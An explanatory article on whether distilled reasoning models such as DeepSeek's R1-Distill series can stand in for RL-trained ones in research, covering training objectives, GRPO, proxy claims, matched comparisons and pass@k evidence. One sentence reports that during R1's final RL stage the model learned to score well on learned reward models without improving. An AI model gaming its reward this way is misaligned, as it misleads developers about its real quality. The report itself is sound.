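# Distilled and Reinforcement-Learned Reasoning Models: Can One Stand In for the Other in Research?

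## What are distilled and RL-trained reasoning models, and why study one in place of the other?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought, before it gives its answer. Two kinds of training produce such models. In reinforcement learning (RL), the developer has the model attempt problems and rewards the attempts that succeed. In distillation, the developer collects chains of thought from a stronger model, the teacher, and trains a smaller model, the student, to reproduce them. The Chinese company DeepSeek released well-known open examples of both in January 2025. It trained DeepSeek-R1 through a process centered on reinforcement learning, and trained six smaller R1-Distill models on text generated during that process.

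The most capable reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. But much of the research on what happens inside reasoning models uses distilled ones, mostly because they cost less.

### Why researchers open the small model

Suppose a researcher wants to know what happens inside DeepSeek-R1 when it breaks off an argument and writes "Wait". The model has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, according to the technical report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). At the usual two bytes per parameter, they take up about 1,342 gigabytes. A common data-centre graphics card holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the parameters alone takes seventeen cards. They can also be stored at one byte each, since DeepSeek used an eight-bit number format in training the underlying model (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). That still takes 671 gigabytes and nine cards, with little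 room left for the computation itself.

R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word). This saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different 37 billion.

A 7-billion-parameter distilled model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It fits on one good gaming card.

Studying a model's internals also takes more resources than running it. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, one of the six students, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096, according to *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification*. Saving one vector per layer takes 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes, or about 262 kilobytes, per token. A 6,000-token chain of thought takes about 1.6 gigabytes, and an experiment may need thousands of chains. Retraining the large model with one change to its training would often be the most informative experiment,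 but it is even less feasible. DeepSeek used 101,000 GPU hours on 512 processors to train the purely RL-trained version of R1.

DeepSeek expected outsiders to use the small models in this way. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the *Nature* version of the report, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) offer them to researchers as a resource for understanding the mechanisms of models with long chains of thought. Almost two years after the models' release, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) still build experiments on R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*. They call both "large reasoning models", the term other authors use for R1 itself.

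### Two training signals

Both kinds of training usually start from a base model, which is a language model that has only been pretrained, meaning trained to predict the next token in a huge body of text. A base model can continue a document, but it hasn't yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) carries on with next-token prediction on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Distillation, in the sense that matters here, is SFT on text from a stronger model. (The word has a wider use. Interconnects' *RL backlog* notes that any loss function would do, though SFT is the usual one.) Kim and colleagues write the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, in the standard form. For a single problem it is

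$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where x is the problem, y is the teacher's written solution, y_t is the token at position t, and θ stands for the student's parameters. Take a position where the teacher wrote "Wait" and the student gives that token a probability of 0.05. The position adds −ln 0.05, about 3.0, to the loss. If training lifts the probability to 0.5, the contribution falls to about 0.7. The probabilities at each position sum to one, so "Wait" can only gain at the expense of whatever the student would otherwise have written.

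In this formula, the student always predicts the next token from the teacher's preceding text, never from its own. The formula also doesn't depend on whether the solution is right. A developer can remove wrong solutions beforehand, as DeepSeek did, but within each remaining solution, the formula gives the tokens in a pointless detour the same weight as those in the decisive step.

In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own solution and a program checks the result, for instance by comparing the final number with a reference answer or by running code against tests. For mathematics problems, DeepSeek gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the reference and 0 otherwise.

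The algorithm that turns these rewards into training is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each problem the model writes a group of answers. GRPO then gives answer i an advantage, a score relative to the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Take a group of four answers with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1. The mean is 0.5. Each reward lies 0.5 away from it, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. Training then makes the first and last answers more likely and the middle two less likely. (The exact size depends on convention, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Software that divides by G − 1 when it computes the standard deviation would give about ±0.87 here.)

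Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If the first answer contains a false step that the model later corrected, that step also gets +1. If the second answer was sound until a slip in the last line, the sound part still gets −1.

When only one of four answers is correct (rewards 1, 0, 0, 0), that answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one has about −0.58, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one does. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias of the method, which gives extra weight to problems that the model nearly always or almost never solves. When all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model gets no training signal from the problem. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) identifies this as a practical weakness on hard problems, where most attempts fail.

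GRPO also limits how far training moves the model. It clips the effect of each update and penalizes divergence from a reference copy of the model.

DeepSeekMath describes SFT and GRPO with a single formula. For each token in a text, both methods take the parameter change that would make that token more likely, multiply it by a coefficient, and add up the results. SFT uses text from a fixed dataset and a coefficient that is always 1, while GRPO uses text from the model being trained and a coefficient that is essentially the advantage, which can be negative.

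So the distillation loss supplies a target for every token, which means 6,000 targets for a 6,000-token solution. GRPO supplies only a reward of one or zero for each of the four answers in the group above, and these rewards determine which of the model's own answers training favours. A model that never writes "Wait" can start to learn the habit from its first distillation example, but under GRPO the habit has to appear by chance in a sampled answer before a reward can strengthen it. The two signals therefore differ in whose text the model trains on and in how training weights that text. Developers can combine them, as in on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher scores each token.

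### How DeepSeek made R1 and its students

DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without any SFT on reasoning. Researchers now call this zero-RL. The prompt contained only an instruction to put reasoning between one pair of tags and an answer between another. In each of 10,400 training steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. The reward combined correctness with a bonus for using the tags. When all 16 answers use the tags, the bonus raises their rewards equally, so it cancels out when GRPO subtracts the mean. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

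R1-Zero's answers also grew longer and more self-critical during training. DeepSeek counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" and found five to seven times as many as at the start. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek presents this as a strategy that emerged from the reward. The timing makes that somewhat uncertain, because DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200 and reports a jump in both performance and length at that step. Pretraining may also have contributed, because DeepSeek acknowledges that V3-Base was trained on a good deal of reasoning text, including web pages with answers from OpenAI's models.

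R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. DeepSeek therefore built R1 with more training stages.

The first was a "cold start". DeepSeek sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept those that were correct and readable, and had human annotators rewrite some of them in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand of these examples. It did this to improve the product, because users like reasoning in the first person. R1 writes "I" where R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns. According to the report, the vivid style of R1's reasoning mainly reflects choices its engineers made, so researchers should be cautious about treating it as a by-product of reinforcement learning.

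Next came a round of RL much like R1-Zero's, with an added reward for keeping to one language.

DeepSeek then used the resulting model to generate training data by rejection sampling. The model generated several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept only the correct ones. It also dropped chains of thought with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. This left about 600,000 reasoning samples. DeepSeek added about 200,000 samples on writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks, many from the training data of its ordinary chat model, DeepSeek-V3. It then started again from V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the whole set.

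DeepSeek then ran a final round of RL for 1,700 steps. Rule-based rewards still scored the checkable problems, while reward models trained on judgements of helpfulness and safety scored the general requests. DeepSeek used these learned rewards only in the last 400 steps, because with longer training the model learned to score well without improving.

| Model | Training | AIME 2024 (%) | ArenaHard (%) |
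|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL on V3-Base | 77.9 | 53.6 |
| R1 Dev1 | SFT of V3-Base on the cold-start examples | 59.0 | 77.0 |
| R1 Dev2 | Dev1 plus RL on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.2 |
| R1 Dev3 | SFT of V3-Base on about 800,000 samples | 78.1 | 75.6 |
| R1 | Dev3 plus the final RL | 79.8 | 92.3 |

ArenaHard measures how often a judge prefers a model's replies to general requests. The cold start raised the model's ArenaHard score but lowered its mathematics performance, and the following RL stage recovered most of that loss.

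DeepSeek restarted from V3-Base to train Dev3, so only text carried over from the first RL stage, not the weights. Dev3 is thus a product of imitation, and it already scores 78.1% on AIME. The final RL stage added less than two points there and far more on ArenaHard. R1 is therefore a mixed model, trained with SFT on reasoning first and RL afterwards. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calls SFT followed by RL the dominant recipe for today's reasoning models. Because R1 mixes the two methods, R1-Zero is the cleaner example of what reinforcement learning does by itself.

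DeepSeek made the R1-Distill series from the same 804,745 samples, which average 5,355 tokens each and total about 4.3 billion tokens. Three quarters of the samples are mathematics and code. DeepSeek describes the data as R1's output, but also says the reasoning samples came from the checkpoint after the first RL stage, before R1 was finished.

The students started as six existing models. Four are from Alibaba's Qwen family: Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B. The other two, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, come from Meta. The two Qwen2.5-Math models had extra pretraining on mathematics, and Meta had already trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to follow instructions, so it is not a base model. DeepSeek fine-tuned each model for two to three passes over the data. It expected RL to improve the students substantially but left it out to show what distillation could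 do alone.

The 7-billion-parameter student scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, a much larger model without this kind of training, scored 9.3%. The student also writes like R1, expressing doubts and correcting itself. This resemblance makes it tempting to study one in place of the other.

### The tools for looking inside

Interpretability research tries to work out how a trained network produces its output. It works mainly with activations, the vectors of numbers inside a model at each layer and token. A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to produce a behaviour, such as reconsidering an earlier step. Researchers often compute one by averaging the activations where the behaviour occurs and subtracting the average where it does not. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small additional network that rewrites each activation as a handful of active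 features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that single features are easier to interpret than raw numbers. Ablation means switching off a component to see what depends on it. A circuit is the subset of a model's components that together carry out a particular behaviour.

Kim and colleagues trained small students on long solutions from reasoning models and found a set of directions shared by the students' weight changes. When they ablated, or removed, those directions, words such as "wait" and "recheck" dropped to between 0.2% and 10% of their former frequency. These students learned by imitation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that learned to write "wait" through reinforcement learning would depend on anything similar.

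### What a proxy claim asserts

A proxy is a model that researchers study in order to learn about a different model, the target. A proxy claim is that a finding in the proxy also holds in the target. An experiment on the proxy supports only the part of the claim about the proxy. To extend the finding to the target, a researcher has to repeat the measurement there or give a reason to think that the two models agree in whatever produces the finding.

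Writers often apply findings from distilled models to RL-trained models without saying so. In their survey, Hu and colleagues conclude from work on internal mechanisms that base models already have the basic reasoning abilities and that RL-trained models learn when to activate them. That work includes a study by Baek and Tegmark of features that steer reasoning, and one by Ward and colleagues, who found that a direction for backtracking already exists in the base model. Kim and colleagues cite both as studies of distilled models. The conclusion may well be true of RL-trained models too, but these two studies did not test it on them.

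Claims that one model can stand in for the other also vary in strength. It is a modest claim that both models have some direction controlling backtracking, and a much stronger one that the direction arises at a similar depth and works through the same kind of circuit. The most literal version, in which a researcher uses one model's vector directly in the other, makes sense only if the models' activations have the same width, and in practice only if the models are closely related.

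Three gaps separate a student such as R1-Distill-Qwen-7B from R1: size, architecture and training method. A proxy claim can fail at any of them.

R1 has about 96 times as many parameters as the student, or about five times as many counting only those used for a given token. Size also affects whether reinforcement learning works. DeepSeek reports that its early RL runs on a 7-billion and a 16-billion-parameter model brought no meaningful gain on AIME, and the answers grew longer and became repetitive. The starting model must matter too, because a later run on Qwen2-Math-7B reached 22.3%, against 7.9% for the ordinary instruction-tuned version.

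R1 and its distilled students have different architectures. R1 is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of many parallel sub-networks, and it uses DeepSeek's own variant of attention. The students are dense transformers, which use all their weights to process every token. A finding about a particular attention head in a student has no obvious counterpart in R1. The students were also pretrained on different data from R1, which is another reason to expect their internals to differ.

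The subject here is the gap in training method, and whether a model trained to imitate reasoning ends up working in the same way as a model rewarded for it. Comparing R1 directly with one of its students cannot answer this, because the two differ in all three ways at once. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for open reasoning models in general in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*. Any two of these models may differ in training signal, reasoning style and computing budget at once, and they ask that comparisons separate these factors.

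The remedy is to keep the base model the same and vary only the training. DeepSeek did this once, putting Qwen2.5-32B through more than 10,000 steps of zero-RL and comparing the result with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which started from the same base. The distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, against 47.0% for the zero-RL model. Interconnects objects that this is the wrong baseline, because zero-RL models are exploratory and not designed to do well on benchmarks. The fair comparison would be with Qwen2.5-32B after the whole R1 recipe. The objection seems right about how to build the best small model, but the comparison it proposes is less useful for studying mechanism. The whole recipe includes two rounds of SFT on written reasoning, so the comparison would no longer show what reinforcement learning does without imitation.

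## Which open models are distilled, which are RL-trained, and what makes a comparison fair?

DeepSeek published the weights of R1, R1-Zero and the six distilled models. *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't list the zero-RL version of Qwen2.5-32B among the released models, so outside researchers can examine only the distilled model from DeepSeek's best-controlled comparison. They have to build their own pairs from models that other developers trained for other purposes, and find out how each one was trained.

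The table covers the models that comparative studies use most. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues, 2025) gives the starting points of several of these models, and Hariri and colleagues tabulate the training of more than a dozen model families. "Teacher" means a model whose written reasoning was used as SFT data.

| Model | Starting model | Teacher | RL on reasoning | Kind |
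|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (1.5B to 70B) | Qwen2.5-Math, Qwen2.5 or Llama 3 | R1 | None | Distilled |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3 8B base | Qwen3-235B-A22B | None | Distilled |
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | None | GRPO | Zero-RL |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (0.5B to 32B) | Qwen2.5, same size | None | PPO | Zero-RL |
| Oat-Zero (1.5B, 7B) | Qwen2.5-Math, same size | None | Yes | Zero-RL |
| SimpleRL-Zoo (14B version) | Qwen2.5-14B | None | Yes, mainly mathematics | Zero-RL |
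| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero, then an earlier version of R1 | GRPO, two rounds | Mixed |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3 32B base | Long chains of thought as a cold start | Yes | Mixed |
| AceReason-Nemotron (7B, 14B) | R1-Distill-Qwen, same size | R1, through the starting model | Yes | Mixed |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning (1.5B) | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1, through the starting model | Yes | Mixed |
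| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI's own, unreleased | Not disclosed | Yes | Mixed |
| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Not disclosed | Yes | Disputed |

### What the names hide

Alibaba's Qwen3 family is known for a four-stage training process: SFT on long chains of thought, RL on reasoning, a stage that merges thinking and non-thinking modes, and a general round of RL. The small models in the family skipped this process. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) point out in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that Qwen3-8B had no RL and learned to reason from the 235-billion-parameter model. A researcher who picked it as the RL-trained counterpart of R1-Distill-Llama-8B would be comparing two distilled models. Even the label "distilled" is imprecise for Qwen3-8B, because part of its training was on-policy distillation, which uses the student's own text, as RL does.

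Sources disagree about how QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, was trained. Hariri and colleagues list it as an RL reasoning model, based on the developer's blog post. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2026) classes it as mixed, with SFT on reasoning demonstrations before the RL. Nvidia also uses the Nemotron name for models trained in different ways. OpenReasoning-Nemotron had only SFT, while AceReason-Nemotron had SFT and then RL.

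Most of the leading recipes combine the two methods, so the "RL-trained model" that researchers ultimately care about is usually a mixed one. A zero-RL model such as Open-Reasoner-Zero is therefore also a proxy, since it lacks the target's SFT stage, just as a distilled model lacks the RL stage. A distilled model may be the better guide to a habit that R1 picked up from its cold-start text, while the zero-RL model is probably the better guide to one that the reward produced.

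The zero-RL models also differ among themselves. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older algorithm than GRPO. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate at each token how much reward the answer will earn. With the settings that Hu, Zhang and colleagues chose, the advantage of the token at position t reduces to

$$\hat{A}_t = R - V(s_t)$$

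where R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and V(s_t) is the critic's estimate just before the model writes that token. Suppose the estimate is 0.3 until the model writes down a useful substitution and 0.8 afterwards. If the answer turns out right, the tokens up to and including the substitution get +0.7 and the later ones +0.2, before a rescaling across the batch. GRPO would give them all the same value. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also dropped the penalty for diverging from a reference model, which DeepSeek kept. Nothing in their objective ties the trained model to its base, and that could matter to anyone measuring how far RL moves a model's weights.

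### What else differs between two released models

The most basic confound is the starting model. Venhoff and colleagues correctly describe their 1.5B pairs as matched in size, but R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B started from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B from the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, they measured 66.5% for the mathematical base and 39.1% for the general one. Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B reached 58.6% after RL, so the distilled model's base outscored the finished RL-trained model. Any internal difference between these two models could come from Alibaba's extra pretraining on mathematics.

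Training data differ almost as much. The R1-Distill samples include mathematics and code, but more than a fifth are general requests, such as creative writing and role-play. Open-Reasoner-Zero trained on about 129,000 mathematics and reasoning problems. *General-Reasoner* (2025) describes both that model and SimpleRL, the project behind *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), as focused on mathematics. A dialogue or debugging feature found only in the distilled model may simply reflect its training data. The choice of problems affects RL-trained models too. *General-Reasoner* applied zero-RL to questions from many subjects, using a small model to check the answers, and got better results than SimpleRL on four broad benchmarks.

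The amount of training is hard to express in a common unit. Hu, Zhang and colleagues report that Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B did slightly better than DeepSeek's zero-RL model from the same base with a tenth of the training steps (1,200 against more than 10,000). But each of their steps used 8,192 answers (64 to each of 128 problems), while each of DeepSeek's used 512. In total, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B learned from about 9.8 million answers, nearly double the little over 5 million used for DeepSeek's model. Distillation makes the comparison harder still, because each of DeepSeek's students had roughly 9 to 13 billion token-level targets, and there is no obvious way to convert between those and rewards of one or zero.

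A difference in output length alone can look like a difference in behaviour. If two models both write "wait" once every 500 tokens, but one writes 2,000 tokens per answer and the other 6,000, the second will have three times as many "waits" per answer with no greater tendency to reconsider. Rates per thousand tokens are therefore safer to compare than counts per answer. Such a length difference can easily arise, as it did between Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning and Phi-4-reasoning-plus. The "plus" version adds a short round of RL to the first model, and Hariri and colleagues note that its reasoning became longer as well as more accurate.

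Length limits also vary between studies: 2,048 tokens for Venhoff and colleagues, 16,000 for Matsutani and colleagues, and 32,768 for DeepSeek. This is one reason Hariri and colleagues want researchers to treat the whole testing procedure as part of what they evaluate. Published scores support their view. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scores 83.9% on MATH-500 in DeepSeek's tests and 93.4% in those of Venhoff and colleagues. Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B rises only from 58.0% in its developers' tests to 58.6% in Venhoff's. The gap between the same two models therefore grows from 26 points to 35. A tighter limit should lower a score, so something else must explain the rise. Part of the reason may be that Venhoff and colleagues used a language model as the grader.

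A distilled model also depends on its teacher, while an RL-trained model may have had no teacher. Sky-T1-32B-Preview was distilled from QwQ-32B-Preview, which scores 50.0% on AIME 2024, about 30 points below R1. QwQ-32B-Preview and R1 both have students based on 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, but there is no reason to expect those students to have learned the same things. If R1-Distill-32B contains something that Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B lacks, the cause may be imitation itself, or it may be that R1 is a far larger model with more to imitate.

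Later training on human preferences matters most for research on safety. DeepSeek trained the safety reward model for R1's last round of RL on 106,000 labelled prompts. Yamaguchi and colleagues found no record of safety training for the models distilled from R1. Those models may not have inherited the effects of R1's safety training either, because the reasoning samples they learned from predate that round. Yamaguchi and colleagues compare distilled models with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI trained with RL and with deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about written safety policies. Because gpt-oss-20b is both their only RL-trained model and the only one with documented safety training of its own, a difference in how it refuses requests could come from the RL or from the safety training.

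### A matched experiment

A fair test would train two copies of one base model on the same problems with the same prompt, one by SFT on a teacher's solutions and the other by RLVR. Neither copy would get any preference training. Ideally the base model predates the spread of machine-written reasoning on the web, so that the RL copy isn't imitating reasoning it saw in pretraining. DeepSeek chose Qwen2-Math-7B for one of its zero-RL runs because Alibaba released it a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. The experimenter would also repeat each kind of training with several random seeds, because a difference between the methods means little unless it is larger than the difference between seeds.

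Deciding when to stop training is harder. If both copies get equal compute, the distilled one will usually end up ahead, because a strong teacher gives it much more to learn from. Experimenters can instead save both copies at intervals and compare versions with equal accuracy on unseen problems, though that may match a barely trained distilled model with a fully trained RL model. A neater solution is to use the finished RL model as the teacher, with its correct solutions as the SFT data for a fresh copy of the base. The two models should then have similar ability, style and response length, and most of the remaining differences would come from the training signal.

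However, this design answers a narrower question than most researchers have. DeepSeek's students learned from a teacher many times their size, so a result about students that learned from a teacher their own size might not apply to them. The self-contained experiment is better for finding out whether training method matters, but researchers who want to know whether R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a good stand-in have to test that model, with its confounds.

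Among released models, comparisons within groups that share a base model come closest to being fair. The first three rows below are the groups that Matsutani and colleagues assembled.

| Shared base | Zero-RL | Distilled | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Oat-Zero-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero-7B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AceReason-Nemotron-7B |
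| Qwen2.5-14B | SimpleRL-Zoo-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AceReason-Nemotron-14B |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | QwQ-32B (disputed) |

Comparing models within a row controls for the starting model but not for the other confounds. The last column helps show what RL adds to imitation. AceReason-Nemotron started from the distilled model beside it, so those two can be compared directly, and the two Phi-4 models allow the same comparison. Seeing what RL does in place of imitation requires the zero-RL column.

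Olmo 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in November 2025, comes closer to the two-copy design. The institute published a 7-billion-parameter base model, a version trained from it with SFT on reasoning traces, and "RL-Zero" versions trained with RL directly from the base. It also published the training data, so researchers can check what each version was trained on. The versions still differ in which problems they were trained on and in how much training they had.

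For work on the models that most existing studies use, the 32B pair is probably the best available. The two models differ in ability, though, and the gap depends heavily on the test. On MATH-500, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scores 94.3% and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scores 92.2%. On AIME 2024, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scores 48.1%, more than 24 points behind. Venhoff and colleagues treat distilled and RL-trained models of similar size as comparable in performance. For this pair, that is reasonable on the easier problems but not on AIME. A researcher can reduce the mismatch by using only problems that both models solve reliably. On harder problems, many of the RL-trained model's chains of thought are failed attempts, so internal differences between the models may reflect success and failure more than how they were trained.

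## Do the two kinds of training change which problems a model solves and how it writes its reasoning?

DeepSeek's distilled 32B model beat the zero-RL model from the same base by more than 25 points on AIME 2024, but that comparison used average single-attempt success rates. A model with a low average may be unable to solve many of the problems, or it may be able to solve most of them, but only occasionally. Researchers tell these cases apart by giving the model many attempts at each problem.

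### Pass@k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a model solves problem i with probability p_i on each independent attempt, its average over a test of N problems is

$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

At k = 1 this is ordinary accuracy.

Suppose a test has two problems. Model A solves the first 90% of the time and the second 0.1% of the time, while model B solves them 50% and 5% of the time. With one attempt per problem, A averages 45% and B averages 27.5%. With 100 attempts, both models are practically certain to solve the first problem, but A has only a 9.5% chance of solving the second, compared with 99.4% for B. Pass@100 is therefore about 55% for A and over 99% for B, and B already leads at k = 3. At large k, pass@k depends almost entirely on the problems that a model rarely solves.

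Nobody knows the true p_i, so researchers draw n answers, where n is at least k, and count the c correct ones. They then compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which is the share of all possible sets of k answers that contain a correct one. One correct answer in ten gives an estimated pass@5 of 0.5.

### The case that RL adds no new ability

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to zero-RL models built on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. On six mathematics benchmarks, the RL-trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led its RL-trained version by about nine points at k = 128.

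They also trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-level math problems from Omni-MATH and tracked both measures during training. All figures below are percentages, and those for Omni-MATH are for problems outside the training set.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
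| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The first 150 training steps bring most of the gain in accuracy and lower pass@256 on Omni-MATH by less than a point. The next 300 steps raise pass@1 on Omni-MATH by 3.2 points and lower pass@256 by 4.4 points. With 128 problems per step, the model had gone through each training problem about 29 times by the end, so some of the later drop in pass@256 may come from repeating a small set too often.

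Yue and colleagues conclude that RL makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and that the base model limits which problems the trained model can solve. This fits their results on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while its RL-trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

Some correct AIME answers could be lucky guesses, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and random guessing has a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 tries. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that seemed easiest to guess and read the chains of thought for the hardest ones that remained. The base model had at least one valid chain for five of the six problems they could judge, and the RL-trained model for four of six. They also found the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a set of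 tests. So guessing doesn't explain the result, though the hand-checked sample is tiny.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards, judged by its single most probable answer. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 samples, and a single sample was right 23.5% of the time.

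R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the zero-RL model Oat-Zero-7B share a base, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Yue and colleagues found that Oat-Zero-7B led this base at small k but lost that lead as k grew, while the distilled model stayed clearly above the base at every k they measured. They take this to mean that the distilled model learned ways of reasoning from R1 that its base did not have.

### What the teacher's text has to contain

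A teacher's solutions show a style of reasoning, but they may also contain mathematics that the student doesn't know. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, tried to separate the two. They sampled 256 solutions from the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for each of 7,500 training problems and removed every problem it never solved. They then fine-tuned it on up to four correct solutions per remaining problem, written by the teacher, QwQ-32B. Since the base model could already solve these problems, the training should have taught it a style of reasoning and little new mathematics.

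This student's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 60% to 68%. At large k, however, the student's advantage over the base model disappeared and in places reversed, much as an RL-trained model's does. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, trained from the same base model, stayed ahead of it throughout. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 70.0% (21 problems), against 56.7% (17 problems) for the base model. Doubling the base model's attempts to 512 didn't help.

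The pattern is clearest in 18 MATH-500 problems that the base model solved one to four times in 256 attempts. The RL-trained model never solved 3 of them, the student that had learned only style never solved 7, and DeepSeek's student never solved 2.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues attribute the losses under RL to how GRPO gets its training signal. If a model solves a problem 4 times in 256, all eight answers in a training group will be wrong about 88% of the time, and the problem then contributes nothing to the update. The weights change in response to easier problems instead, and those changes can make correct answers to the hard problem even rarer.

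They conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it brings new knowledge. The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of new knowledge, because DeepSeek's student also had a different teacher and about 800,000 examples, compared with at most 30,000. But it shows that after SFT on a stronger model's reasoning, a model can lose the ability to solve some of the hardest problems it could solve before, so this kind of loss isn't unique to RL.

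Another experiment by Kim, Shrestha and colleagues counts against the view that RL only makes old solutions more frequent. Fine-tuning the base model on its own correct solutions barely changed its test accuracy, from 62.6% to 63.4%. Fine-tuning it on the RL-trained model's correct solutions raised its accuracy to 74.2%, close to the RL-trained model's 74.8%. The RL-trained model's solutions were therefore better in some way, but the researchers could not find the difference in surface features. Those solutions were not longer than the base model's, and they contained fewer words such as "wait".

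Distillation can also work with very little training data. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on R1's solutions to 920 old AIME problems, using one solution per problem and keeping the wrong ones. The distilled model scored 61.2% on AIME 2024. DAPO-32B, the best of three zero-RL models trained from the same base, scored 50.6%, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B scored 41.9%. With eight attempts per problem, the distilled model reached 82.7%, DAPO-32B 71.3% and the base model 46.9%.

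The 920 solutions probably contained little mathematics that a 32-billion-parameter model had never seen. This is some evidence against the idea that new knowledge explains the distilled model's lead, although eight attempts are too few to show whether it would stay ahead at k = 256.

### Longer training, and where the dispute stands

The best-known reply to Yue and colleagues is that the RL runs they examined were too short. ProRL, an Nvidia project from 2025, trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for much longer than usual and reported that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve. The resulting model, Nemotron-Research-Reasoning, is one of the mixed models in the earlier table.

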